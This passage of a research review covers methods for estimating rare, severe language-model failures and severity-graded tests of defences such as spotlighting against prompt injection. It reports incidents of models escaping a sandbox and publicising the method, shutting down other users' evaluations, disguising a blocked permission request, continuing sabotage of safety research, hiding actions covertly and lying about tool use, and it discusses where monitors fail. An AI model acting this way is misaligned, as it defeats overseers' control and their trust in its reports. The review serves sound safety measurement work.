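Wu and Hilton used an error measure that is infinite when the estimate is zero. They avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

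That decision determined which method scored better. When the scoring penalized both kinds of error about equally, a splitting method by Parulekar and Liu outperformed the recombination method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it erred toward overestimates. These comparisons are uncertain for the rarest tokens because, at a true probability of one in a billion, four billion prompts contain only about four hits, which gives the reference value itself a standard error of 48%.

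### Splitting and the exceedance curve

Splitting reaches a rare, severe failure by way of milder and more common ones. For severity thresholds s<sub>1</sub> < s<sub>2</sub> < … < s<sub>m</sub>:

P(severity ≥ s<sub>m</sub>) = P(≥ s<sub>1</sub>) × P(≥ s<sub>2</sub>, given ≥ s<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(≥ s<sub>m</sub>, given ≥ s<sub>m−1</sub>)

A probability of one in 10,000 becomes four steps of one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step.

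Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, applies this to prompts. It starts with 1,000 prompts from the artificial reference distribution and measures the severity of each answer. The lowest severity among the worst 100 answers becomes the first threshold. The method then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 answers, keeping a change only if the new answer still reaches the threshold, until it again has 1,000 samples. The worst 100 of these set the second threshold, and the process repeats. If n of the last 1,000 samples reach the target severity after j thresholds, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1<sup>j</sup> × n/1,000.

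Eshra and colleagues measure two behaviours. For over-generation, severity is the length of the answer in tokens. For degenerate repetition, it is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the answer repeats the same sequences of two to four tokens. A program can calculate both exactly, which avoids errors from a judge.

Every threshold comes with its own probability, so one run gives several points on an exceedance curve. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting:

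| Length of answer | Share of reference prompts with an answer at least this long |
|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.034% |

The run used 3,700 prompts, from which direct sampling would have found about one answer of 20,000 tokens. Extrapolation can also fail badly. A Pareto tail fitted to the curve's first two points would put the chance of a 20,000-token answer at about two in a million, 150 times lower than the splitting estimate. The curve for the open model Qwen3-14B is even flatter. About 1% of prompts produce at least 562 tokens and 0.39% produce at least 20,000, so roughly two in five answers that reach 562 tokens also reach 20,000.

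These percentages depend heavily on the choice of prompts and are not deployment rates. On one set of reference prompts, the probability of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. When the researchers built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, the figure for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the first set for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that those prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary use.

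In four test cases, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error of direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those cases.

Splitting uses only the order of severities, so in principle it could work with a ranked scale such as Owiredu-Ashley's seven levels, but a coarse scale would produce many ties, which Eshra and colleagues note can bias the estimate. A bigger difficulty is that splitting works only if mild failures lead towards severe ones. Answer length may well meet this condition, since a small change to a prompt that draws a long answer can draw a longer one. But as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, whether an agent deleted important data is a clear question even when no natural score measures how close it came. Without such a score, splitting cannot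 move step by step towards the failure.

### Other ways to direct the search

The cross-entropy method finds where failures occur and samples more from there. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem. The method starts by choosing every name and number with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it uses the resulting distribution as the proposal for importance sampling.

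Directed sampling worked because the failures were concentrated. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling. Most other reductions were between twofold and 20-fold, and there was almost no reduction where errors were spread out.

Kim and colleagues count a failure only when a vote among several answers to the same problem comes out wrong, which filters out occasional slips. Their best result, a 156-fold saving, was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 votes. For the same model and problem, the saving was less than threefold with eight votes and 6% with four. The method is therefore good at finding inputs that a model reliably gets wrong, but much less useful for failures that happen once in many attempts at the same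 input.

The title's "five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Kim and colleagues measured failure rates of about one in 10,000 or higher. On one problem, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, a useful distinction between two models that both score above 99.9%. Where they saw no failures, they report an upper limit of 0.00053%, but that comes from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three and does not depend on directed sampling. The reference values come from redrawing a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so they can't account for errors that would appear only in fresh answers.

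Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and tilt the distribution of answers towards extreme scores. If φ(x) is the score of answer x, the tilted distribution is proportional to:

p(x) × e<sup>−λφ(x)</sup>

If each extra point of score makes an answer ten times rarer, setting λ to −2.3 multiplies the answer's probability by ten for each point, so all scores become equally common. To sample from this distribution, the method cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. Combining samples from several values of λ recovers the original distribution of scores, which gives the exceedance curve.

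Dorman and colleagues tested this on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a standard formula for reading difficulty as the score. They compared the results with 4.2 million directly sampled stories. The tilted samples covered scores that direct sampling never reached, so there is no independent check on the probabilities there. Some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size when the runs were twice as long, so Dorman and colleagues think the estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

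Weighted ensembles apply a kind of splitting within a single answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique from protein simulations. Suppose a model has begun 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten seem to be heading towards a failure. The method replaces all 1,000 with 500 copies drawn from those ten, which share their total weight of 0.01, and 500 drawn from the other 990, which share the remaining 0.99. Each copy drawn from the ten now has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of those copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000. The original model writes every token, so the estimate is right on average even if the guess about which answers are heading towards failure is poor.

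Liu and colleagues tried this on toxic stories from another small story-writing model, with 14,336 samples per run. Their reference probability was 1.24 in 100,000, from about a million direct samples. The average estimate from the best versions was within 5% of that figure, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the direct samples contain only 13 failures, which leaves the reference uncertain by 28%, so these errors can't show which method is more accurate.

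The spread between runs is more informative. The best version's spread matched that of direct sampling with about twice as many samples. Angell and colleagues' method had a wider spread than direct sampling, far from a 10- to 20-fold saving. A rival group ran this test on a model that Angell and colleagues had not used, but the result suggests that a saving measured on one task may not carry over to another.

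The methods differ in what they keep fixed and in the access they require:

| Method | Stays fixed | Varies | Access needed | Smallest probability checked by direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (Wu and Hilton) | Output token | Prompt | Model weights | 1 in a billion, on tiny models |
| Altered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Prompt | Answer | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 |
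| Cross-entropy (Kim and colleagues) | Problem template | Names and numbers in the prompt | Answers only | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Prompt | Answer | Answers, continued from any point | At best about 1 in a million |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Prompt | Answer | Model's internal states for the best version | About 1 in 80,000 |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers could use RareTrap or the cross-entropy method. A simpler weighted ensemble also works without access to the model's internal states, but it did worse than direct sampling on the toxic stories.

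### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

The model described earlier gives harmful answer A in 0.002% of cases and B in 0.008%. Suppose a different altered copy gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. A thousand samples from this copy will contain about 500 failures, as before, but there is a 99% chance that none is a B. The estimate is then two in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1% of runs, a B appears with a weight of eight and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but a developer who does only one run can't rely on its estimate.

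Nothing in the typical run reveals the problem. Half of the answers are failures and all of their weights are equal, which is what a perfect run would look like. Yang and colleagues separate the two things that a proposal has to get right:

variance of the estimate ÷ (true probability)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and D measures how unevenly the proposal represents the different kinds of failure. Both altered copies have an r of about one half. For the first, D is zero and the right-hand side is 1/k. For the second, the right-hand side is about 64,000/k, more than six times worse than the 10,000/k of direct sampling. A tester can estimate r from the samples but would underestimate D, because the samples are missing the answers that would make it look large.

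Drawing half of the samples from the original model caps every weight at two, so a rare B can no longer inflate the estimate 80-fold. But a run of 1,000 samples still has a 96% chance of containing no B, and its estimate will then be a fifth of the true value.

The toxic stories provide a real case of this. Liu and colleagues set up each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of passing lower thresholds. The results, in stories per 100,000, are points on an exceedance curve:

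| Toxicity score at least | Direct sampling | Altered copy | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

The altered copy, built to produce the most toxic stories, missed more than half of the probability at the lowest threshold. A proposal aimed at one severity can therefore estimate that part of the curve well and still distort the rest. The same can happen when a developer widens its definition of harm after collecting the samples.

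Long answers make coverage harder because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the original model makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable than the proposal does, the answer's weight is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 14,000. Most of these experiments used single replies from small models, while an agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens.

Some evidence suggests that directed sampling can work for much rarer events. Yang and colleagues tested their own importance sampler on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and compared its estimates with independent reference probabilities. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference. They also report that Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about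 one in 100,000, because changing one answer a little at a time may never reach an isolated kind of failure.

### When the judge errs more often than the model fails

When an automated judge decides what counts as a failure, all these methods estimate the probability that the judge flags an answer. If the true probability of failure is p, and the judge misses a share m of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, then:

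share flagged = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If the failure rate p is one in a million and the judge's false positive rate f is one in 10,000, a judge that misses no failures flags 101 answers in a million, and 100 of them are harmless. More samples reduce the noise in the estimate but leave it about 100 times too high. Subtracting f helps only if f is known very accurately. People would have to check the judge's verdict on about ten billion harmless answers to estimate f to within a tenth of p.

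Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not measure how often. Their main result could be sensitive to the error rate. Suppose a model never gave a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 at random. With 10,000 answers per query, the judge would flag at least one answer as harmful for about 63% of queries.

In the table of five models, the judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's queries. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every model, it could therefore be at most about one in 50,000 answers, and false alarms would account for no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the rate may differ between models, because a model that discusses a request before declining it probably triggers more false alarms than one that refuses in a single line.

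Importance sampling can increase the error that a false alarm causes in a single run. In the first example, a real failure has a weight of 0.0002, but a refusal has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about two, because refusals are more common in the original model than in the copy. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 1,000 answers as a failure, the estimate rises from one in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000.

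Directed sampling produces a few hundred flagged answers instead of a handful among millions, so people can read them all. They can start with the answers that have the largest weights and remove the false alarms before adding up the rest.

Missed failures are harder to correct. People can also read a sample of the answers the judge passed, and a sample from the altered copy should contain more missed failures because the copy fails more often than the original. But if the judge never recognises some kind of failure, a search guided by its verdicts won't be steered toward that kind, and the copy may produce few examples of it.

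A search for extreme scores also tends to find answers for which the score is no longer meaningful. Dorman and colleagues looked for children's stories that were very hard to read. The highest-scoring ones were often strings of repeated syllables rather than difficult prose, including one in which "ru" appeared more than 50 times in a row. The reading formula counts characters, words and sentences, so a very long nonsense word raises the score as advanced vocabulary would. The estimated probability of a high score may be accurate even though gibberish accounts for most of it.

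## Experiments: defences scored by severity as well as frequency

Most trials of defences report only the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A trial that also grades the severity of every failure gives one exceedance curve with the defence and one without. If the curves cross, the defended system may have fewer failures overall but more of the worst kind.

### Two curves that cross

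Owiredu-Ashley ran such a trial on agents that read hidden instructions, using AgentDojo, a simulated office with e-mail, a calendar and file storage. The hidden instruction in one of the five attacks was to delete a file. In two others it was to send information to an outside address and then delete something, and in the remaining two it was to e-mail an outsider or invite one to an event. A program placed each episode on the scale from L0 (no harm) to L6 (an escalating chain) by comparing the agent's actions with the attacker's goal.

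The main defence was spotlighting, which puts markers around outside material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. For GPT-4o mini, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. The grades give a less encouraging picture:

| Worst action in the episode | No defence (50 episodes) | Spotlighting (50 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| L3 or worse | 35 (70%) | 31 (62%) |
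| L4 or worse | 31 (62%) | 27 (54%) |
| L5 or worse | 1 (2%) | 3 (6%) |
| L6 | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

The curves cross between L4 and L5. With spotlighting, there were six fewer episodes at L4 and one more at each of L5 and L6. At face value, these counts mean the defence would do more harm than good if one L5 and one L6 episode together were worse than six L4 episodes.

The benchmark's success check also missed some harm. Without the defence, it recorded 24 successful attacks, but the agent took a harmful action in 35 episodes.

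### What four severe episodes can establish

The crossing depends on four episodes, one without the defence and three with it. If spotlighting had no effect on severity, those four would fall at random between the two groups of 50, and a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 62% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

That test treats the two groups as separate samples, although both contain the same tasks and attacks. A paired comparison could be a little more favourable to the claim. In the best case, the attack that caused severe harm without the defence also did so with it, and two other attacks became severe with the defence. Even then, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. The fall in the attack success rate is not well established either, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 55% of the time.

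A larger trial could settle the question cheaply. If the true rates at L5 or worse were 2% and 6%, about 400 episodes per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Owiredu-Ashley's 410 episodes cost less than $15 in total, so 800 would cost about $30 at the same average cost per episode.

The result also depends on how L6 chains are graded. Three language models that graded the same episodes rated every L6 chain as L4. If those chains counted as L4, there would be no episodes above L4 without the defence and one with it. The models' rating is defensible. The standard example of L6 is e-mailing content to an outsider and then deleting the sent message, and those actions rate L4 and L3 separately. It is debatable whether the combination is worse than giving an outsider lasting access to a file, which is L5.

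The trial shows that an attack success rate can fall while the number of severe episodes rises, so a developer can't infer one from the other. It does not establish that spotlighting made the tail worse. It also gives no information about spotlighting's effect on the three newer models tested, which took no harmful actions even without the defence. Two of them had only 25 undefended episodes each, so the 95% upper bound on each model's undefended rate of harmful actions is 11%.

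### Safer behaviour and greater risk

Newer models may fail less often and still pose more risk. In its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. This is the risk that a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

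This explanation combines three changes, which are easier to separate in a formula:

severe failures per year = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures that are severe

Suppose failures per use halve, the share that are severe triples, and use grows tenfold. Per use, mild failures become rarer and severe ones 50% more common, so the per-use curves from before and after the change cross. Wider use then raises the yearly curve tenfold at every severity, so the model has five times as many failures a year as before and 15 times as many severe ones.

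Anthropic has the most evidence for the fall in failures per use. In one test, the model had to finish a difficult task in a simulated production system, under time pressure and with no human to consult. It took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, the lowest rate of the five models and versions tested. In a broader automated audit, behaviours related to deception fell by more than half from Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. Anthropic also monitored internal use and found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs.

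Most of the evidence that individual failures have worse consequences comes from incidents with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. A less capable model might have shown the same poor judgement in the first case without being able to escape. But Anthropic reports only "a few dozen significant incidents" and does not grade them on a common scale, so nobody can calculate what share of failures were severe for this model or its predecessors.

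Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mostly to wider use and partly to somewhat worse behaviour in the earlier versions. But wider use is hard to separate from worse consequences, because people gave Mythos Preview harder tasks, more permissions and less supervision than earlier models, each of which could make a given mistake more harmful.

One external test measured how often models start a failure separately from how often they continue one, as splitting does. The testers gave each model a record of work in which it had already taken small steps to compromise AI safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Without such a record, Mythos Preview never compromised the research. The later version's overall risk of sabotage would be lower than Opus 4.6's only if it started sabotage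 less than about 43% as often (3% divided by 7%). The test can't show whether it does, and the testers warn that models may behave better when they recognise a test.

The tests also covered long sessions poorly, and Anthropic was most concerned about severe failures in those sessions. The company spent 24 hours testing the model for misalignment before letting employees use it as an agent, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Long sessions on networked computers were also difficult to imitate in the automated audit. The measured fall in failures is therefore stronger evidence about short, simulated tasks than about the settings where the severe incidents occurred.

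The final version of Mythos Preview may be an example of training that removed the severe failures first. Anthropic adjusted the training after seeing the incidents, and found that the final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake but showed none of the same severe misbehaviour. Anthropic does not report how much people had used the final version, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

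Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a more capable model makes as many attempts, more of them may succeed, so the developer has to improve its defences to keep the risk constant.

### What anti-scheming training left behind

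OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some rare but more serious failures remained.

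That does not mean the training made severe failures more common. Suppose 1% of o3's original covert actions were serious, which is 0.13% of all runs, and the training removed none of them. They would make up about a third of the remaining failures, so the average remaining failure would be much worse than before, even though the rate of serious failures had not changed. The same caution applies to Owiredu-Ashley's remark that the episodes that spotlighting failed to stop "became more dangerous".

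A large reduction also limits how much worse the tail can get. After training, o3's rate of covert actions of any severity was at most 0.4% in these tests. The curves from before and after training could therefore cross only at severities that fewer than 0.4% of runs reached before training. The main doubt is whether the reduction applies outside tests. The models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions.

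### Ranking models by their worst answers

Expected shortfall (ES) could in principle reveal differences in the tail that an average hides. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranks 11 language models by ES on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula that combines their scores gives extra weight to the harshest judge, so scores of 0, 0 and 1 combine to 0.78 rather than their average of 0.33.

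The next step combines the four kinds of harm into one severity:

H = 1 − (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>)(1 − h<sub>3</sub>)(1 − h<sub>4</sub>)

severity = −ln(1 − H)

The logarithm spreads out the worst answers. An H of 0.9 becomes a severity of 2.3, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. With 901 prompts, the 95% ES covers the worst 45 or so. These are the results for six of the models, with the last column calculated from the other two:

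| Model | Mean severity | 95% ES | Share of total severity from the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide important differences in the tail, but their results give little support for this. Ranking all 11 models by mean severity gives the same order as ranking them by ES, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. The researchers also state that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their main results, any two models whose ES differs by a factor of two have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

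The last column, which is more relevant to defences, shows that models with lower average severity have more of it concentrated in their worst answers. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the mean fell by 65% and the ES by 55%, so the tail improved somewhat less. This is weak evidence about defences because the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, and because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges.

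The size of the improvement in the tail also depends on the scale. The paper reports the ES of H without the logarithm as well, which fell by only 20% between the same two models, from 0.965 to 0.772. Abhishek and colleagues describe both scores as meaningful only for ranking, in which case neither percentage measures how much less harmful the worst answers became. The order of the two models is more reliable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on both scales.

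Even the worst 5% of these prompts are far from catastrophic. The benchmark grades single answers, mostly to English prompts, and a model can score well by refusing to answer. Its results therefore can't show whether an agent would do something irreversible.

### Training with a limit on the tail

Developers can also try to control the tail during training. Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its safety training, and developers often try to prevent this by limiting the average increase in loss on safety examples, where loss measures how improbable a known safe answer is under the model. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that the average increase can be small even when the loss rises sharply on a few examples. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, the loss could rise by 2 on 5% of safety examples and stay the same on the rest.

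They proposed a chance constraint, under which the loss may rise by more than a threshold τ on at most a share α of safety examples. This limits value at risk (VaR), so by itself it would allow unlimited damage to the worst examples. But training requires a formula that changes gradually, so they replaced the count of violations with a sloping penalty:

(1/n) × Σ max(1 + β(d<sub>i</sub> − τ), 0) ≤ α

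Here d<sub>i</sub> is the increase in loss on safety example i, and β sets the slope. The penalty is at least 1 for every violation, so any model that satisfies the formula also satisfies the original limit.

The replacement provides more protection than the count. In the main experiments, τ was 0.1, β was 10 and α was 0.05, which reduces each term to 10 × max(d<sub>i</sub>, 0). The average of max(d<sub>i</sub>, 0) therefore can't exceed 0.005. Setting v to zero in the formula for ES divides this average by 0.05, so the 95% ES of the increases is at most 0.1. The method therefore limits the tail through an average, but unlike in the usual average, improvements on some examples can't cancel out losses on others.

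At each training step, the method makes the smallest change to the normal update that should keep the model within the limit. It estimates this from batches of only ten safety examples, so the model can still exceed the limit during training.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three open models and three tasks. In the main experiments, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning to recognise positive and negative film reviews:

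| Classifier's probability of harm | Share of answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Share of answers, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Above about 0.95 | 5% | 1% |

The share above 0.4 fell by 38% and the share above 0.95 by about 80%, so the constraint thinned this tail more than the rest of the distribution. A probability can't exceed 1, so a large drop in the share of answers near 1 lowers the 99th percentile only slightly. It fell less than 5%, from 0.992 to 0.947, while the median fell from 0.446 to 0.272, which can make the tail seem to have improved less than the rest.

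It is less clear that the chance constraint caused the improvement. SafeLoRA is an older method that corrects the model after fine-tuning and sets no limit on violations. Its 95th percentile was 0.840 and its 99th was 0.970, compared with 0.827 and 0.947 for the constraint. Only seven of the 700 answers in each run lie above the 99th percentile. The model's 99th percentile was 0.961 before the harmful fine-tuning, so the constraint mostly preserved the safety the model already had.

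When the same model was trained on school mathematics, the constraint cut the share of answers above 0.4 from 64% to 36%, but the model solved only 27% of the problems, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step also took about twice as long.

This tail contains the answers that the classifier is most confident are harmful, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones. Testing whether the constraint reduces severe harm would require grading severity separately.

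### Why a defence might remove only mild failures

A defence should reduce mild and severe failures by similar proportions if both have the same cause. In the AgentDojo trial, for example, an episode's severity depends largely on what the attacker asks for. A defence that made the agent ignore a random fifth of hidden instructions would lower the exceedance curve by about a fifth at every severity level, so the curves with and without the defence would not cross. Anyone who predicts a crossing therefore needs to explain why the defence would affect severe failures differently.

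One explanation is that a set of training examples, like a small test set, can miss a rare kind of failure altogether. Training on those examples won't reduce the rare failure unless what the model learns from them generalises to it. Adding more ordinary examples is inefficient because nearly all of them will show the common failures again. The incidents with Mythos Preview suggest a similar gap in testing, since a developer can't train against behaviour that its tests never produce.

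An attack blocked on one route can also succeed through another. Owiredu-Ashley tested a second defence, which removed risky tools from the agent's menu. It reduced the measured attack success rate to zero, but one attack still leaked information through a tool that remained available. The benchmark counted this case as a successful defence because its check covered only one route.

In that case the attack caused similar harm another way, but a blocked agent can also do something worse than its original action. Anthropic describes an early version of Mythos Preview that tried to start a process with higher permissions. When a safeguard blocked it, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same request. A second safeguard stopped it. If the second safeguard had failed, the first block would have led to a concealed violation instead of an open one. A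 trial that ends at the first blocked action would not record the disguised attempt.

Monitoring protects best against harms that take many steps. Suppose a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful action. If serious damage takes 100 such actions, the monitor has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If a single action is enough, 95% of attempts get through. Anthropic similarly argues that catching even a small share of attempts to sabotage safety research would probably be enough, because employees would then look for others. It considers the same monitoring weaker against a model that launches an unsupervised copy of itself, since one success could have serious consequences. An imperfect monitor may therefore help least against the most severe failures.

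### Defences that target severe harms first

Some developers aim their strongest defences at the most severe failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity requests. Testing found no jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that Anthropic rated critical in severity. But the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

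An attack success rate that counted every harmful answer equally might therefore show a decline in safety, even if the extra safeguards had made the most dangerous kinds of misuse rarer. Mild failures would then be more common and severe ones rarer, the reverse of the AgentDojo result. The published results do not establish that the exceedance curves cross in this way, because they include no severity-graded comparison of the model with and without the safeguards. Anthropic also accepts that the cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests, which an exceedance curve of harmful answers does not show.

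Targeted defences cover only the severe harms their designers chose. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Filters on user requests offer limited protection when a model takes a harmful action during a legitimate task. If misuse accounted for half of all severe failures and the filters stopped 90% of it, the rate of severe failures would fall by only 45%.

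## Observation: failures counted in deployed systems

Counts from deployed systems can show how often failures happen in ordinary use. Tests of a defence can't, because the researchers choose the attacks. An analyst needs three things to turn these counts into an exceedance curve: the exposure over which the failures happened, a severity for each failure, and either complete reporting or a good estimate of how much goes unreported. Only the data on driverless cars come close to including all three.

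| Source | Exposure | Severity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT replies | Known | Not graded | Random sample of consumer chats |
| Claude conversations | Known | Potential for harm, graded | Large sample of consumer chats |
| Incident databases | Mostly unknown | Ranked | Mostly what the press covers |
| Waymo crashes | Known, in miles | Graded by injury | Required by the regulator |

### ChatGPT replies

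OpenAI can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A separate grader model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

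The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest were with three earlier models. Eleven of the 20 behaviours are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

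| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay and the live product, because the forecast was also far off when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of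 about 2.5 with a perfect replay.

A forecast that needs no simulation is that every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average on the score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rate changed less. Developers care most about large changes, so the average understates how useful the simulation is, although nobody knows beforehand which rates will change a lot.

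That average also barely reflects rare behaviours, because the score depends mostly on common ones. In the simulation, the loss on fabricated facts was 73 times as large as the gain on extremism.

The check against real traffic can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000, those errors would account for more than half of GPT-5.4's recorded rate for self-harm.

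OpenAI says the method can measure rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages, which would be a single case in a sample of 200,000. An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to be more common to be found reliably. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice a new kind if it appears at least ten times. To be 95% sure that up to ten new kinds would all appear that often in 700,000 conversations, they need each kind to occur at least once in 35,000 replies on average. A new kind just below that threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

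The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of these models, so catching it was an easy test. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures.

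The simulation is harder to recognize as a test than standard safety evaluations are. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with 99% or more of the conversations from standard evaluations. Any tendency of a model to behave better when it detects a test should therefore have little effect on the simulation's results.

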